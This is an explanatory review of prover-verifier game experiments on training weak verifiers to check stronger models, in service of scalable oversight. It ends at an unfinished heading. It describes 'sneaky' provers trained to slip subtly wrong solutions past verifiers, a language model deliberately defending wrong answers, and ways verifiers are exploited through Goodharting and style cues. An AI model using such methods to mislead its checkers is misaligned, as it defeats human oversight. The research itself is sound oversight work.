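# Verifier-to-prover capability gaps in prover-verifier game experiments

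## The game, and what it means for a prover to be stronger than its verifier

A prover-verifier game trains two machine-learning models against each other so that the weaker one learns to check the stronger one's work. The stronger model, the prover, writes a solution to a problem or argues for an answer. The weaker model, the verifier, reads this and decides whether to accept it. The prover is untrusted because part of its training rewards it for getting false answers accepted. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the game with small neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) played it with large language models at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*.

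The motivation is scalable oversight, the problem of how people or weaker systems can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If a small model can learn to catch a large model's false arguments, people may be able to do the same with AI systems more capable than they are. The definitions of the game show why experiments are needed to find how much weaker the verifier can be before this fails.

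### One problem, two roles

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school arithmetic problems, each with a single known answer. In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age. A good solution gives Shawna's age as 3 × 3 = 9 and her father's as 5 × 9 = 45. A misleading solution might give Shawna's age as 3 + 3 = 6 and her father's as 5 × 6 = 30. Its arithmetic is right, but it misreads "three times as old" as "three years older", which a careless reader could miss.

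The game trains a single language model to play the prover in two roles, and the prompt sets the role. In the helpful role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier receives only the problem and the solution. It returns a verifier score, which is higher the more likely it rates the solution to be correct.

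A solution counts as correct here if a grading program finds that its final answer matches the known one, even if the reasoning contains errors. The reasoning matters only because a weak verifier that cannot reliably find the answer itself has little else to judge the solution by.

In Anil and colleagues' slightly different version of the game, the problems were yes-or-no questions and a single prover always argued for "yes". It therefore helped the verifier when "yes" was true and worked against it when "yes" was false. In arithmetic, where many wrong answers are possible, splitting the prover into a helpful role and an adversarial one has the same effect.

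### Completeness and soundness

Write x for a problem, z for a proposed solution and v(x, z) for the verifier score, which in the theory lies between 0 and 1. Let h(x) be the helpful prover's solution. Kirchner and colleagues then ask for two properties:

- Completeness: for every problem x, the solution h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover s in a class H and every problem x, if s(x) is incorrect then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

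Either property is easy to get without the other. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound, and useless.

The second definition depends heavily on the choice of the class H. Kirchner and colleagues take H to be the model family of the helpful prover, because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size and architecture, trained in a certain way. Soundness in this sense is relative to a particular class of provers, so a verifier that no prover of one size can fool may still be fooled by a larger one.

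Their definition of completeness also requires both the prover to be right and the verifier to agree. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, require only that the verifier accept whenever the prover is right. They point out that a model can realistically get some problems wrong while giving correct, checkable proofs for others. This narrower definition is more useful for comparing verifiers, since the two-part definition counts a prover's failure to solve a problem as a failure of completeness even when the verifier has made no mistake.

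No neural network meets either standard exactly, so in their experiments Kirchner and colleagues settle for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions and rarely accepts incorrect solutions that an attacker found with limited optimisation. The last condition is much weaker than soundness, because an experiment can only test the attacks that somebody ran.

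### Why the verifier moves first

The theory must specify which player commits to a strategy first. In a Stackelberg game, a standard model in game theory, the leader openly commits to a strategy, and the follower makes its best reply. A pair of strategies is a Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower cannot improve on its reply and the leader cannot do better by changing its strategy, given how the follower would respond. In a verifier-leading equilibrium, the verifier fixes its scoring rule, and the prover then does as well as it can against that rule.

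Suppose the verifier commits to accepting any solution with correct arithmetic. The best sneaky reply to the age problem is then the solution above that ends in 30, and the verifier loses. A verifier that anticipates this reply will choose a stricter rule, perhaps one that also checks each line against the wording of the problem.

The verifier's loss measures how far its scores are from the truth, giving equal weight to helpful and sneaky solutions. The prover's reward must be higher for any solution that fits the assigned role than for any that does not. Among solutions that fit the role, the reward must increase with the verifier's score.

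Anil and colleagues analyzed eight possible orders of play and found that the equilibria coincide with the complete and sound protocols only when the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information about the answer, a strategy the researchers call "flooding the zone". If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its rule, it can pick the rule "output the right answer" and ignore the prover. If the two commit simultaneously, before the problem appears, they can get stuck in a state where the verifier disregards all messages and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

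### What the theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues prove a version of this result for their game as Theorem 1. Let H contain every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, so there is no limit on what a prover can write. Then a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they belong to a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium.

The important half of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some equilibrium the verifier gives a score above zero to a wrong solution of the age problem, such as the one that ends in 30. The verifier's loss at equilibrium is zero, so the sneaky prover cannot already be offering that solution. The prover could therefore earn more by switching to it on this one problem and leaving its other outputs unchanged. This means that the prover was not making its best reply, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

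The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the prover can change its output on one problem without affecting its output on any other. An unrestricted class of mappings allows this, but a neural network with shared weights does not. The second is that the verifier's loss is zero at equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues take this as known. Kim and Lee, who prove a close variant of the result, explain that it holds because the available verifiers include a perfect classifier. Anil and colleagues similarly assume, in describing the problem, that the verifier's class contains a complete and sound policy.

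So the theorem identifies which verifiers are sound. It does not establish whether a verifier of a given size can become sound, because it assumes that a good enough verifier exists. Verifier size does not appear in the theorem.

As Kim and Lee note, the verifier at equilibrium need not be a perfect classifier. It may reject correct answers in a form it cannot follow, provided that it accepts the helpful prover's solutions and no wrong ones. A weak verifier could therefore still succeed in principle by rejecting any solution not written in short, explicit steps, while the helpful prover learns to write that way. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular small network can do this.

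Language models also fall outside the theorem's conditions, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. They sample their outputs randomly, they can realise only some of all possible mappings, and no known result ensures that training will find an equilibrium efficiently. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the earlier result of Anil and colleagues depends on its restrictions on the players' strategies. If these are relaxed, there are some problems for which being at an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a valid proof system. The paper restores the link between equilibria and valid proof systems by judging both players on their worst case instead of their average, but it too has to assume that the problem has a valid proof system.

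### The classical guarantee and its absence here

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from complexity theory, where a weak verifier can reliably check claims made by a far more powerful prover. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, gives the standard definition of an interactive proof. The prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier may toss coins and must finish in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. Some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but the verifier rejects a false claim with probability at least 1/2, whatever the prover does.

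A classic protocol for graphs (networks of points joined by lines) shows how this is possible. The prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs are different, a sufficiently powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same up to relabelling, the shuffled graph gives no information about which one the verifier picked, and even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A false claim therefore survives one round with probability 1/2, and k rounds with probability 2^-k.

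Interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in the class PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long. In complexity theory, the verifier is safe even when the prover has unlimited computing power, because its safety comes from a proof about the protocol, and extra computing power does not help the prover guess a coin toss it has never seen.

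A learned verifier's rule for accepting solutions comes from training on examples, and no proof limits how often it accepts a false argument. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which pairs language models as prover and verifier without further training, places the problem near the limit of the verifier's competence, where it may reject good arguments or miss the flaw in bad ones. If that is right, a more capable prover can be more dangerous simply because it can steer the argument towards that limit, though how much more dangerous has to be measured.

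### Ways to measure the gap

The prover and verifier see the same problem but differ in ability. In some related experiments on debate between models, the stronger side's advantage is instead access to a text hidden from the judge. Researchers have measured the difference in ability in several ways, which do not always agree.

Kirchner and colleagues compare models by pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training. Their prover and verifiers all come from the GPT-4 family, and they describe each verifier by its compute as a fraction of the prover's, from 10^-4 to 1. This fraction, the relative verifier size, is a reasonable guide to the capability gap within one family, since the models presumably differ in little besides scale.

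Kim and Lee pair a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, with a prover of 7 billion, a ratio of roughly 1 to 5. But the verifier is a Qwen2 model and the prover a Llama 2 model, from different developers and different years, and parameter counts don't measure the amount or quality of the text each model learned from. Before further training, the prover solved only 9.6% of the test problems. The parameter ratio alone therefore can't establish that the verifier was worse at arithmetic than the prover.

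In a graph-comparison task, Hammond and Adam-Day vary the number of layers in the verifier's network. Theory gives an exact limit on what a network of a given depth can work out unaided in this task, but it cannot be this precise for language models. The paper's general definition of the game instead uses performance, requiring that the verifier cannot solve the problem alone and that any prover can. A score on the task is the measure closest to what matters, and often the only one available for commercial models whose developers publish neither compute nor parameter counts. But the gap it shows depends on the task, so two models can be far apart in chemistry and equal in arithmetic.

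Converting a compute ratio into a parameter ratio requires an assumption about training data, because training compute is roughly proportional to parameter count times the amount of training data. If developers increase data in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the parameter ratio is the square root of the compute ratio. A verifier with 10^-3 of the prover's compute then has √0.001 ≈ 0.032 of its parameters, or about 1/32. If both models train on the same amount of data, the two ratios are equal.

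| Verifier's share of the prover's compute | Share of parameters, if data grows with parameters | Share of parameters, if both use the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 10^-3 | about 1/32 | 1/1,000 |
| 10^-4 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |

The gap may therefore be smaller than "a thousandth of the compute" suggests. Under the first assumption, a prover with 100 billion parameters would be paired with a verifier with about 3 billion, which is small but not trivially weak.

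### Why a low average error is not soundness

Experiments usually report how often a verifier accepts wrong solutions on average. If the figure is 5%, an attacker who submits one wrong solution will probably fail. If the attacker can submit 20, and each has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, the probability that the verifier accepts at least one is 1 - 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Repetition has the opposite effect in a classical proof, where the prover must pass every round. A prover with even odds of passing each round has less than one chance in a million of passing twenty.

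Independence is an idealisation, and assuming it can make the prover's chance of success look too high or too low. If the verifier's errors all fall on the same few problems, trying again on a different problem achieves nothing. But a prover in training does much better than independent guessing, because the verifier's score after each attempt shows which wrong solutions came closest to being accepted, and later attempts can build on those. Soundness concerns the worst case, whether the prover can reach any wrong solution that the verifier would accept, so the verifier's average error rate is a poor guide to it.

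Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, keep the two quantities separate. Their theorems limit the chance that a verifier accepts any given false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses, assuming that each check has a known chance of exposing an error. They also ran a test in which a language model deliberately defended wrong answers to a weaker model acting as verifier. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of attempts (the fool rate) when the prover simply argued its case, and in 9.1% when the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. They do not treat either figure as an estimate of their theoretical limit, because the test covered two strategies and the limit has to hold for all of them.

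## Small networks in which the gap can be set exactly

With very small networks, an experimenter can decide in advance what the verifier is unable to work out alone, which nobody can say precisely for language models. Anil and colleagues did this by hiding all or part of the problem from the verifier, and Hammond and Adam-Day did it by limiting the number of layers in the verifier's network.

### A hidden bit

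The simpler of the two tasks in Anil and colleagues is called the binary erasure channel, after a textbook model of a communication line that sometimes loses a symbol. The prover sees one bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The verifier sees only the prover's message and must say what the bit is. Whatever the bit is, the prover does best when the verifier answers 1.

The prover can send any of 16 symbols, except that it can send "1" only when the bit is 1 and "0" only when the bit is 0. It can always send the other symbols, so they prove nothing. Receiving "1" therefore proves that the bit is 1, and the verifier has to learn to accept only that symbol.

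Competition between the two players pushes the verifier towards this rule. Treat all the other symbols as a single blank. Write a for the probability that the prover sends "1" when the bit is 1, and b for the probability that it sends "0" when the bit is 0. Leaving out a small smoothing term, a verifier that has adapted to this prover will answer 1 to a blank with probability

q = (1 − a) / (2 − a − b),

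which is the share of blanks that come from a 1. Suppose a and b both start at 1/2, so that q is also 1/2. When the bit is 0, a blank works half the time and the symbol "0" never does, so the prover stops sending "0". As b falls to 0, q falls to 1/3. When the bit is 1, the symbol "1" always works and a blank now works only a third of the time, so a rises. As a approaches 1, q approaches 0, and blanks stop working altogether.

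Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the usual way of training a network by small corrections, reaches this outcome from any starting point at which the prover might send any permitted message. The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. If the prover commits to its strategy first, the same kind of training leads it to send only blanks, which is the "flooding the zone" failure described earlier. In the experiment, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for each prover update, and the verifier had learned the right rule after roughly 400 steps.

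### Where to look

The second task is a visual search. Each problem is a 10-by-10-pixel picture, coloured red and blue, that contains one 3-by-3-pixel plus sign. The question is whether the plus is blue, and the prover always argues that it is. The prover's network takes the whole picture as input and sends the verifier a list of 32 numbers.

The verifier converts these numbers into positions for four windows on the picture, each magnified by a factor of two. It then feeds their contents into a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values. Each window covers about a quarter of the picture, so four could in principle cover all of it, and the classifier presumably limits the verifier more than the windows do. A weighted sum can recognise a plus at a fixed place in a window but cannot search for one at an unknown place, so the verifier depends on the prover to point a window at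 the right spot.

The players converged on a protocol based on coordinates. When the plus is blue, the prover sends the plus's position, so one of the windows always shows the plus in the same place. When the plus is red, the prover sends the position of the patch that looks most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejects it.

Anil and colleagues had to balance training carefully to reach this protocol. They first trained the prover to solve the problem alone, to about 80% accuracy, so that its early messages would contain something useful and the verifier would not learn to ignore them. Training the prover to convergence beforehand made the results worse. During the game, they raised the number of prover updates per verifier update, up to 15, whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75%. So even in a toy problem, the prover's effective strength depended on its training schedule as well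 as its network.

### Attacks on a frozen verifier

High accuracy during training does not show that a verifier is checking anything, because the prover may have some accidental habit that differs between true and false cases, and the verifier may have learned to spot it. Anil and colleagues also wanted the protocol to hold against provers more capable than the one in training. They therefore froze each trained verifier and attacked it in two ways.

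One attack continued training the prover against the frozen verifier for 500 more steps. The other adjusted the message directly instead of the prover's network. It started from the prover's message and ran up to 300 steps of L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to make the verifier more confident in the answer the prover was defending. This attack can tailor a message to each problem and can produce messages that the prover's network might never learn to produce.

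In the hidden-bit task, the frozen verifier accepted every true case and rejected every false one under both attacks. In the visual search task, it did the same against the retrained prover, and scored 0.99 on false cases against directly optimised messages. For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained other verifiers with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the right answer. These verifiers also accepted every true case but scored zero on false cases under both attacks, because their training gave them no incentive to check the prover's messages.

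The scores for false cases appear to be specificity, the share of false cases that the verifier rejects, which is the term used in the captions. The tables label them "precision", the share of accepted cases that are true, but a verifier that accepts every true case cannot have a precision of zero.

The near-perfect scores are also best cases. In the hidden-bit task, training continued until the frozen verifier scored 1.0, so a perfect score was the condition for stopping. Once the verifier accepts only the symbol "1", a prover holding a 0 has no way to convince it. In the visual search, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and the published figures come from the best of four runs, at the point in training where the frozen verifier did best against optimised messages. Anil and colleagues add that there may be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept.

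Neither experiment measured how the result depends on the verifier's capacity. In the hidden-bit task, Anil and colleagues tried networks 32 and 100 units wide only while tuning the training, and they say just that the larger width was crucial. Later work on larger pictures doesn't measure this dependence either. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) reports soundness of 99.94% in a related game on ImageNet-1k, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. But its verifier and both provers are two-layer networks, and it measures soundness against the adversary that the verifier trained with.

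In both of Anil and colleagues' tasks, the prover's advantage lay mostly in the information it had access to. They expected harder problems to limit the verifier more naturally. For example, a small network cannot search every combination of numbers from a long list for one that adds up to a given total, but it can check a combination it is given.

### Two layers against five

Hammond and Adam-Day showed both players the whole problem and limited the verifier's computation instead. The verifier had to decide whether two graphs were isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the points of one would give the other. The prover argued that they were. Both players used a graph neural network, in which each layer lets every point combine its own information with that of its neighbours. The prover had five layers and the verifier had two, so each point in the verifier's network received information from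 at most two steps away.

Such a network can distinguish two graphs only if a classical procedure called the Weisfeiler-Leman test can. The test first gives every point the same colour. In each round, every point takes a new colour based on its present colour and the colours of its neighbours, and two points get the same new colour only if they agree on both. If the two graphs ever differ in how many points have each colour, they cannot be isomorphic. A network with k layers can distinguish only the pairs of graphs that the test distinguishes within k rounds.

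For example, a seven-point chain and a graph made of a triangle and a separate four-point chain both have seven points and six lines.

| Round | Chain of seven | Triangle and chain of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points with one neighbour, 5 with two | 2 points with one neighbour, 5 with two |
| 2 | 2 ends, 2 points next to an end, 3 others | 2 ends, 2 points next to an end, 3 others |
| 3 | A point next to an end has one of the "others" on its far side | A point next to an end has another point of its own kind on its far side |

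The test needs three rounds to tell these graphs apart, so a five-layer prover can do it and a two-layer verifier alone cannot. Some pairs of graphs cannot be told apart in any number of rounds. For example, every point in a ring of six points or in two separate triangles has exactly two neighbours, so all the points keep the same colour.

Hammond and Adam-Day generated 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 7 to 11 points each and held out a fifth for evaluation. Half the pairs are isomorphic. Of the other half, the test distinguishes 10% in one round and 20% in exactly two, while the remaining 70% need more. A two-layer verifier that only compared colours would therefore be right about all the isomorphic pairs and 30% of the others, an accuracy of 50% + 15% = 65%.

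This figure is only an approximate ceiling, because a network could exceed it by learning which kinds of graph tend to appear in non-isomorphic pairs. Hammond and Adam-Day made half of the isomorphic pairs by shuffling the vertices of graphs taken from non-isomorphic pairs, which weakens this clue but does not seem to remove it.

### Asking for a match

In Hammond and Adam-Day's neural interactive proof (nip) protocol, the verifier and the prover exchange messages over several rounds before the verifier decides. In the graph task, the messages identify nodes, so the verifier can use a simple strategy of picking a random node in one graph and asking the prover for its match in the other. If the prover returns a similar node, the graphs are probably isomorphic.

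The example above shows how this can make up for missing layers, provided that the verifier's network takes account of which points the players have picked. Suppose the verifier picks the middle of the chain of seven. If the prover replies with a point on the chain of four, two layers are enough to detect the difference, because every point there is an end or next to one. The prover's only other option is a corner of the triangle, where a line joins the picked point's two neighbours. No line joins the two neighbours in the chain of seven, and two layers are enough to detect this difference too when the picked points are marked. The verifier can therefore compare how each graph looks from a single point instead of comparing the two whole graphs.

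The verifier can't use this strategy in a one-message protocol, because it can't ask questions. If the prover chooses the point, it can choose one in a region where the two graphs agree. In the experiment, verifiers using nip learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, while those using the one-message game of Anil and colleagues, or either of two protocols with two provers, did not improve. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has an unusually easy solution for a verifier that can question a single prover. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that nip would do better on other tasks.

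The experiment is useful here mainly because Hammond and Adam-Day varied the width and number of layers of the verifier's network. As a baseline, they ran the same protocol with a prover that sent random messages, so the verifier had no help. Larger verifiers solved the task and smaller ones did not. The trained prover made the most difference to verifiers in between, which could solve the task only with help.

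This pattern suggests that the gap can be too wide or too narrow for the game to be useful. A verifier with enough layers needs little help from the prover, and one that is too small cannot use the prover's answers. In the other protocols, where the verifiers had not learned a workable strategy, adding layers made little difference. Data set size also mattered under nip, where accuracy jumped at about 10,000 pairs, so a verifier that is large enough for a task may still fail if it has too few examples.

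### Average losses and worst-case losses

Letting the verifier ask questions also expands the class of problems the game can handle in theory. The one-message game corresponds to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short written proof that is easy to check. With questions, the class grows to PSPACE, as in classical interactive proofs.

Questions are not enough unless the players' losses also reward the right behaviour. Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol valid if its two worst-case error rates, ε_c and ε_s, add up to less than 1. The first, ε_c, is the highest probability, over all true cases, that the verifier rejects. The second, ε_s, is the highest probability, over all false cases and all available provers, that it accepts. A verifier that ignores the problem and accepts with probability p has ε_c = 1 − p and ε_s = p, which add up to exactly 1, so a valid protocol beats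 blind guessing even in the worst case.

The theorem of Anil and colleagues on equilibria no longer holds once its restrictions are relaxed. Hammond and Adam-Day prove this in their Proposition 7 with an example in which the protocol may make some errors. The problems are the numbers 0 to 3, and the odd numbers are the true cases. The verifier always accepts the message "1", accepts "2" with probability 5/8 and accepts "0" with probability 3/8. The prover sends "1" for odd numbers and "0" for even ones, and none of its available strategies sends "1" for an even number. The protocol is valid because the verifier never rejects a true case and no available prover can get a false one accepted with probability above 5/8. But it is not an equilibrium, because when the number is 2 the prover would do better to send "2", which the verifier accepts more often than "0".

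An equilibrium can also fail to be valid, because the one-message game scores its players on their average loss. Suppose a verifier must divide its time between two rules. Rule A is right about a very common true case, but it always rejects a rare true case and accepts a rare false one half the time. Rule B is right about both rare cases but rejects the common one. If the verifier follows each rule half the time, its worst error rates are 0.5 on true cases and 0.25 on false ones. These add up to less than 1, so the protocol is valid. But the common case dominates the average loss, so training favours rule A. If the verifier follows rule A nine times out of ten, the rates become 0.9 and 0.45, which add up to more than 1, and the protocol is no longer valid.

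Under nip, both players are scored on their worst cases. The verifier's loss is the worst error rate on true cases plus the worst error rate on false ones, and the prover's loss is the first rate minus the second. Both players therefore gain when the verifier accepts true cases, and they conflict only over false ones. By Theorem 8, if a problem has any valid protocol, a prover and verifier form one exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium with the verifier moving first.

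"Approximate" means that each player's loss is within some tolerance of the best it could achieve. For the prover, the tolerance e is 1 minus the lowest combined error of any valid protocol. To see why a valid protocol meets this condition, suppose it did not. The prover could then switch to a strategy with error rates ε_c′ and ε_s′ that lowers its loss by at least e, so that

ε_c − ε_s ≥ ε_c′ − ε_s′ + e.

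Since ε_s already covers every prover, it is at least as large as ε_s′. Adding 2ε_s to the left side and 2ε_s′ to the right therefore preserves the inequality and gives

ε_c + ε_s ≥ ε_c′ + ε_s′ + e ≥ 1,

which contradicts the assumption that the protocol was valid.

This tolerance is very large. If the best protocol has a combined error of 0.1, then e is 0.9, and a prover can fall almost 0.9 short of its best reply and still count as being at equilibrium. The theorem separates protocols that beat guessing in the worst case from those that do not, but it does not identify the ones with low error.

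The graph experiment did not test these worst-case losses. Both players learned through PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves average reward, and Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge leaving out some of the more advanced training methods that the theory suggests. The accuracies are also averages over test pairs, measured with the prover trained alongside the verifier.

Such a prover can be a poor attacker. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a related game on images of handwritten digits, an adversarial network's training broke down once the verifier became sound. If the verifier later developed a weakness, the network needed time to exploit it, while an optimiser run separately on each image could find it at once. Hammond and Adam-Day report no comparable attack on a frozen graph verifier.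 Their results show how much a verifier of a given depth can gain from a prover it has trained with, but not how many non-isomorphic pairs a new prover could persuade it to accept.

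## How a large prover is trained against a much smaller verifier

Kirchner and colleagues train language models with a method they call checkability training. It repeatedly retrains the verifier on solutions from earlier versions of the prover, including the false ones that fooled earlier verifiers. In the setting they studied most closely, the verifier has a relative size of 10^-3.

### What happens in a round

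Before the game, the prover and verifier had light training on mathematical text, including proofs and derivations written by people. That text included some of the problems used later, so the prover was already fairly good at the task. Kirchner and colleagues also ran the game with models without this preparation, and training went much the same way.

The problems come from GSM, a standard collection of grade-school word problems. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems generated with ChatGPT so that a shortage of data would not limit the players. They split the combined set randomly and evenly between the prover and the verifier, so the verifier cannot use memorised answers to score the prover's training solutions.

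Each round has four steps:

1. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's problems from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. They train a fresh copy of the small model to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
3. They freeze this verifier and train a fresh copy of the large model against it by reinforcement learning, in both the helpful and the sneaky role.
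4. They add solutions from the new prover to the collection for the next round.

No weights carry over from one round to the next. The number of solutions per problem stays fixed, so new solutions replace some of the old ones. The amount of verifier training is also fixed, so a verifier in round 5 has had no more training than the one in round 0, and any improvement must come from the mixture of solutions it trained on. Hammond and Adam-Day later adopted this practice of retraining from scratch on past outputs in an experiment on checking code.

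In both roles, the prover is prompted to write a detailed solution that explains every step. The sneaky prover is also told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly to make a study aid, and is warned of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. In the main run, a round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones.

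### Training the verifier on comparisons

In the theory, the verifier score lies between 0 and 1. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues let it be any number, written V(x, z) for a solution z to a problem x, and train the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem. If z₊ is correct and z₋ is incorrect, the loss for the pair is

−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) converts the difference in scores into a probability that z₊ is the better solution. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.) Suppose the verifier scores the incorrect solution at 1.2 and the correct one at 0.4. The difference is −0.8 and the loss is about 1.17. If the two scores were the other way round, the loss would be about 0.37.

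This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every solution to one problem would not change it. A second term, λV², removes this freedom by penalising scores far from zero. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no classification, gave similar overall results in early experiments, and Kirchner and colleagues chose comparisons because they were easier to engineer.

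### Three ways to reward the prover

The reward that worked best is called Signed Relative Convincingness (SRC). For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let V′ be a solution's verifier score minus the average score of its batch. The reward is then

- V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky);
- −V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution does not fit the role;
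- −1 if V′ is zero or below, whether or not the solution fits the role.

Suppose four solutions, A to D, have scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.9, and that A and C are wrong while B and D are right. Subtracting the average score, 0.1, gives V′ values of 1.1, 0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. The table shows the rewards these solutions would earn in either role, and under the two alternatives that Kirchner and colleagues tried.

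| Solution | Verifier score | SRC, sneaky | SRC, helpful | CGC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 1.2 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1.2 | −2 | 1.2 |
| B (right) | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C (wrong) | −0.3 | −1 | −1 | −0.3 | −2 | −0.3 |
| D (right) | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Under the Correctness-Gated Convincingness (CGC) reward, a solution that fits the prover's role receives its verifier score, and any other solution receives a fixed penalty of −2, which in practice is below every verifier score.

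The two rewards differ most for a sneaky prover that cannot yet write a convincing wrong solution. Under CGC, the unconvincing wrong solution C gets a much higher reward than the convincing right solution B, so the prover can first learn to be wrong and later learn to be convincing. Under SRC, B gets a higher reward than C, and being wrong raises the reward only if the solution still scores above its batch average. This keeps the sneaky prover close to the kind of solution the verifier accepts.

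One condition of the equilibrium theorem is that every solution that fits the role earns more than every solution that does not. CGC meets this condition and SRC does not, but CGC worked less well in training. The theorem describes an ideal end point, and even when a reward has the right end point, training can approach it poorly or never reach it.

The third reward is the verifier's score alone, with no roles. Kirchner and colleagues call training with it "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The prover is not told to deceive, but as it pushes the score higher, it eventually finds wrong solutions that score better than right ones. Each round continues until the prover's accuracy falls below 20%, and the verifier then trains on solutions from every stage of that decline. This training made verifiers somewhat harder to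 exploit. A pilot study with ten human judges found no significant change in how well they could assess the solutions, but the pilot had design flaws and is weak evidence either way.

### When the two roles write differently

With SRC, the sneaky prover needed more training steps each round before its wrong solutions became convincing, as one would expect if the verifier were improving. With CGC, the number of steps fell between rounds 1 and 3 and did not start rising again until round 5.

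Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under CGC the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settle into different styles. Most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are incorrect, so the verifier can use style to predict correctness. Suppose that 90% of helpful solutions are right and 95% of sneaky ones are wrong. A verifier that relied only on style would classify 92.5% of an even mixture correctly without checking any arithmetic. A sneaky prover could then fool it in the next round just by copying the helpful style. Anil and colleagues had worried about the same kind of accidental clue in their small networks.

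To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small discriminator, a model that predicts which role wrote a given solution. They trained a separate one for every 400 steps of prover training and measured each by its ROC AUC, the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair of solutions, one from each role. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With SRC, the AUC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With CGC, the roles remained easy to tell apart in every round.

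The discriminator is so small that it probably relies on surface features, which supports the explanation. But the evidence is only correlational, since nobody tested whether the verifier improves under CGC when both roles are forced into a common style. The near-chance figure in the last SRC round may also have a simpler cause, since the sneaky prover takes longer to start giving wrong answers in later rounds, and both roles may be writing similar, mostly correct solutions for much of the round.

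CGC was also at a disadvantage because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the share of solutions from each past round for SRC at this verifier size, then used the same shares for CGC. They acknowledge that better settings or more rounds might have helped. They ran no human evaluation of the CGC solutions.

### Accuracy and the legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same large model without a verifier, rewarding it only when a grading program accepted its final answer. Its accuracy rose well above that of the prover trained for checkability. Its solutions also grew longer, solving each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. After about 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply because solutions were reaching the maximum length.

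Checkability training kept the solutions readable. On the problem about Aliya's age, the initial model gives two terse calculations. By round 5, the helpful prover restates each fact from the problem before using it and names each quantity it calculates. Accuracy improved from round to round but dipped at the end of each one. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the dips occur because one network plays both prover roles, so training it to write wrong solutions in one role may harm its performance in the other.

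The legibility tax is the accuracy lost by training the prover for checkability rather than for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues give accuracies only in charts, but Kim and Lee put them at 60% for checkability training and 80% for correctness-only training, a tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that checkability training improved accuracy by half as much as correctness-only training. Together, these figures imply that the initial model solved about 40% of the problems.

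The size of the legibility tax depends on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. The 20-point difference is between two particular models and is not a fixed trade-off between accuracy and legibility.

### What human judges could check

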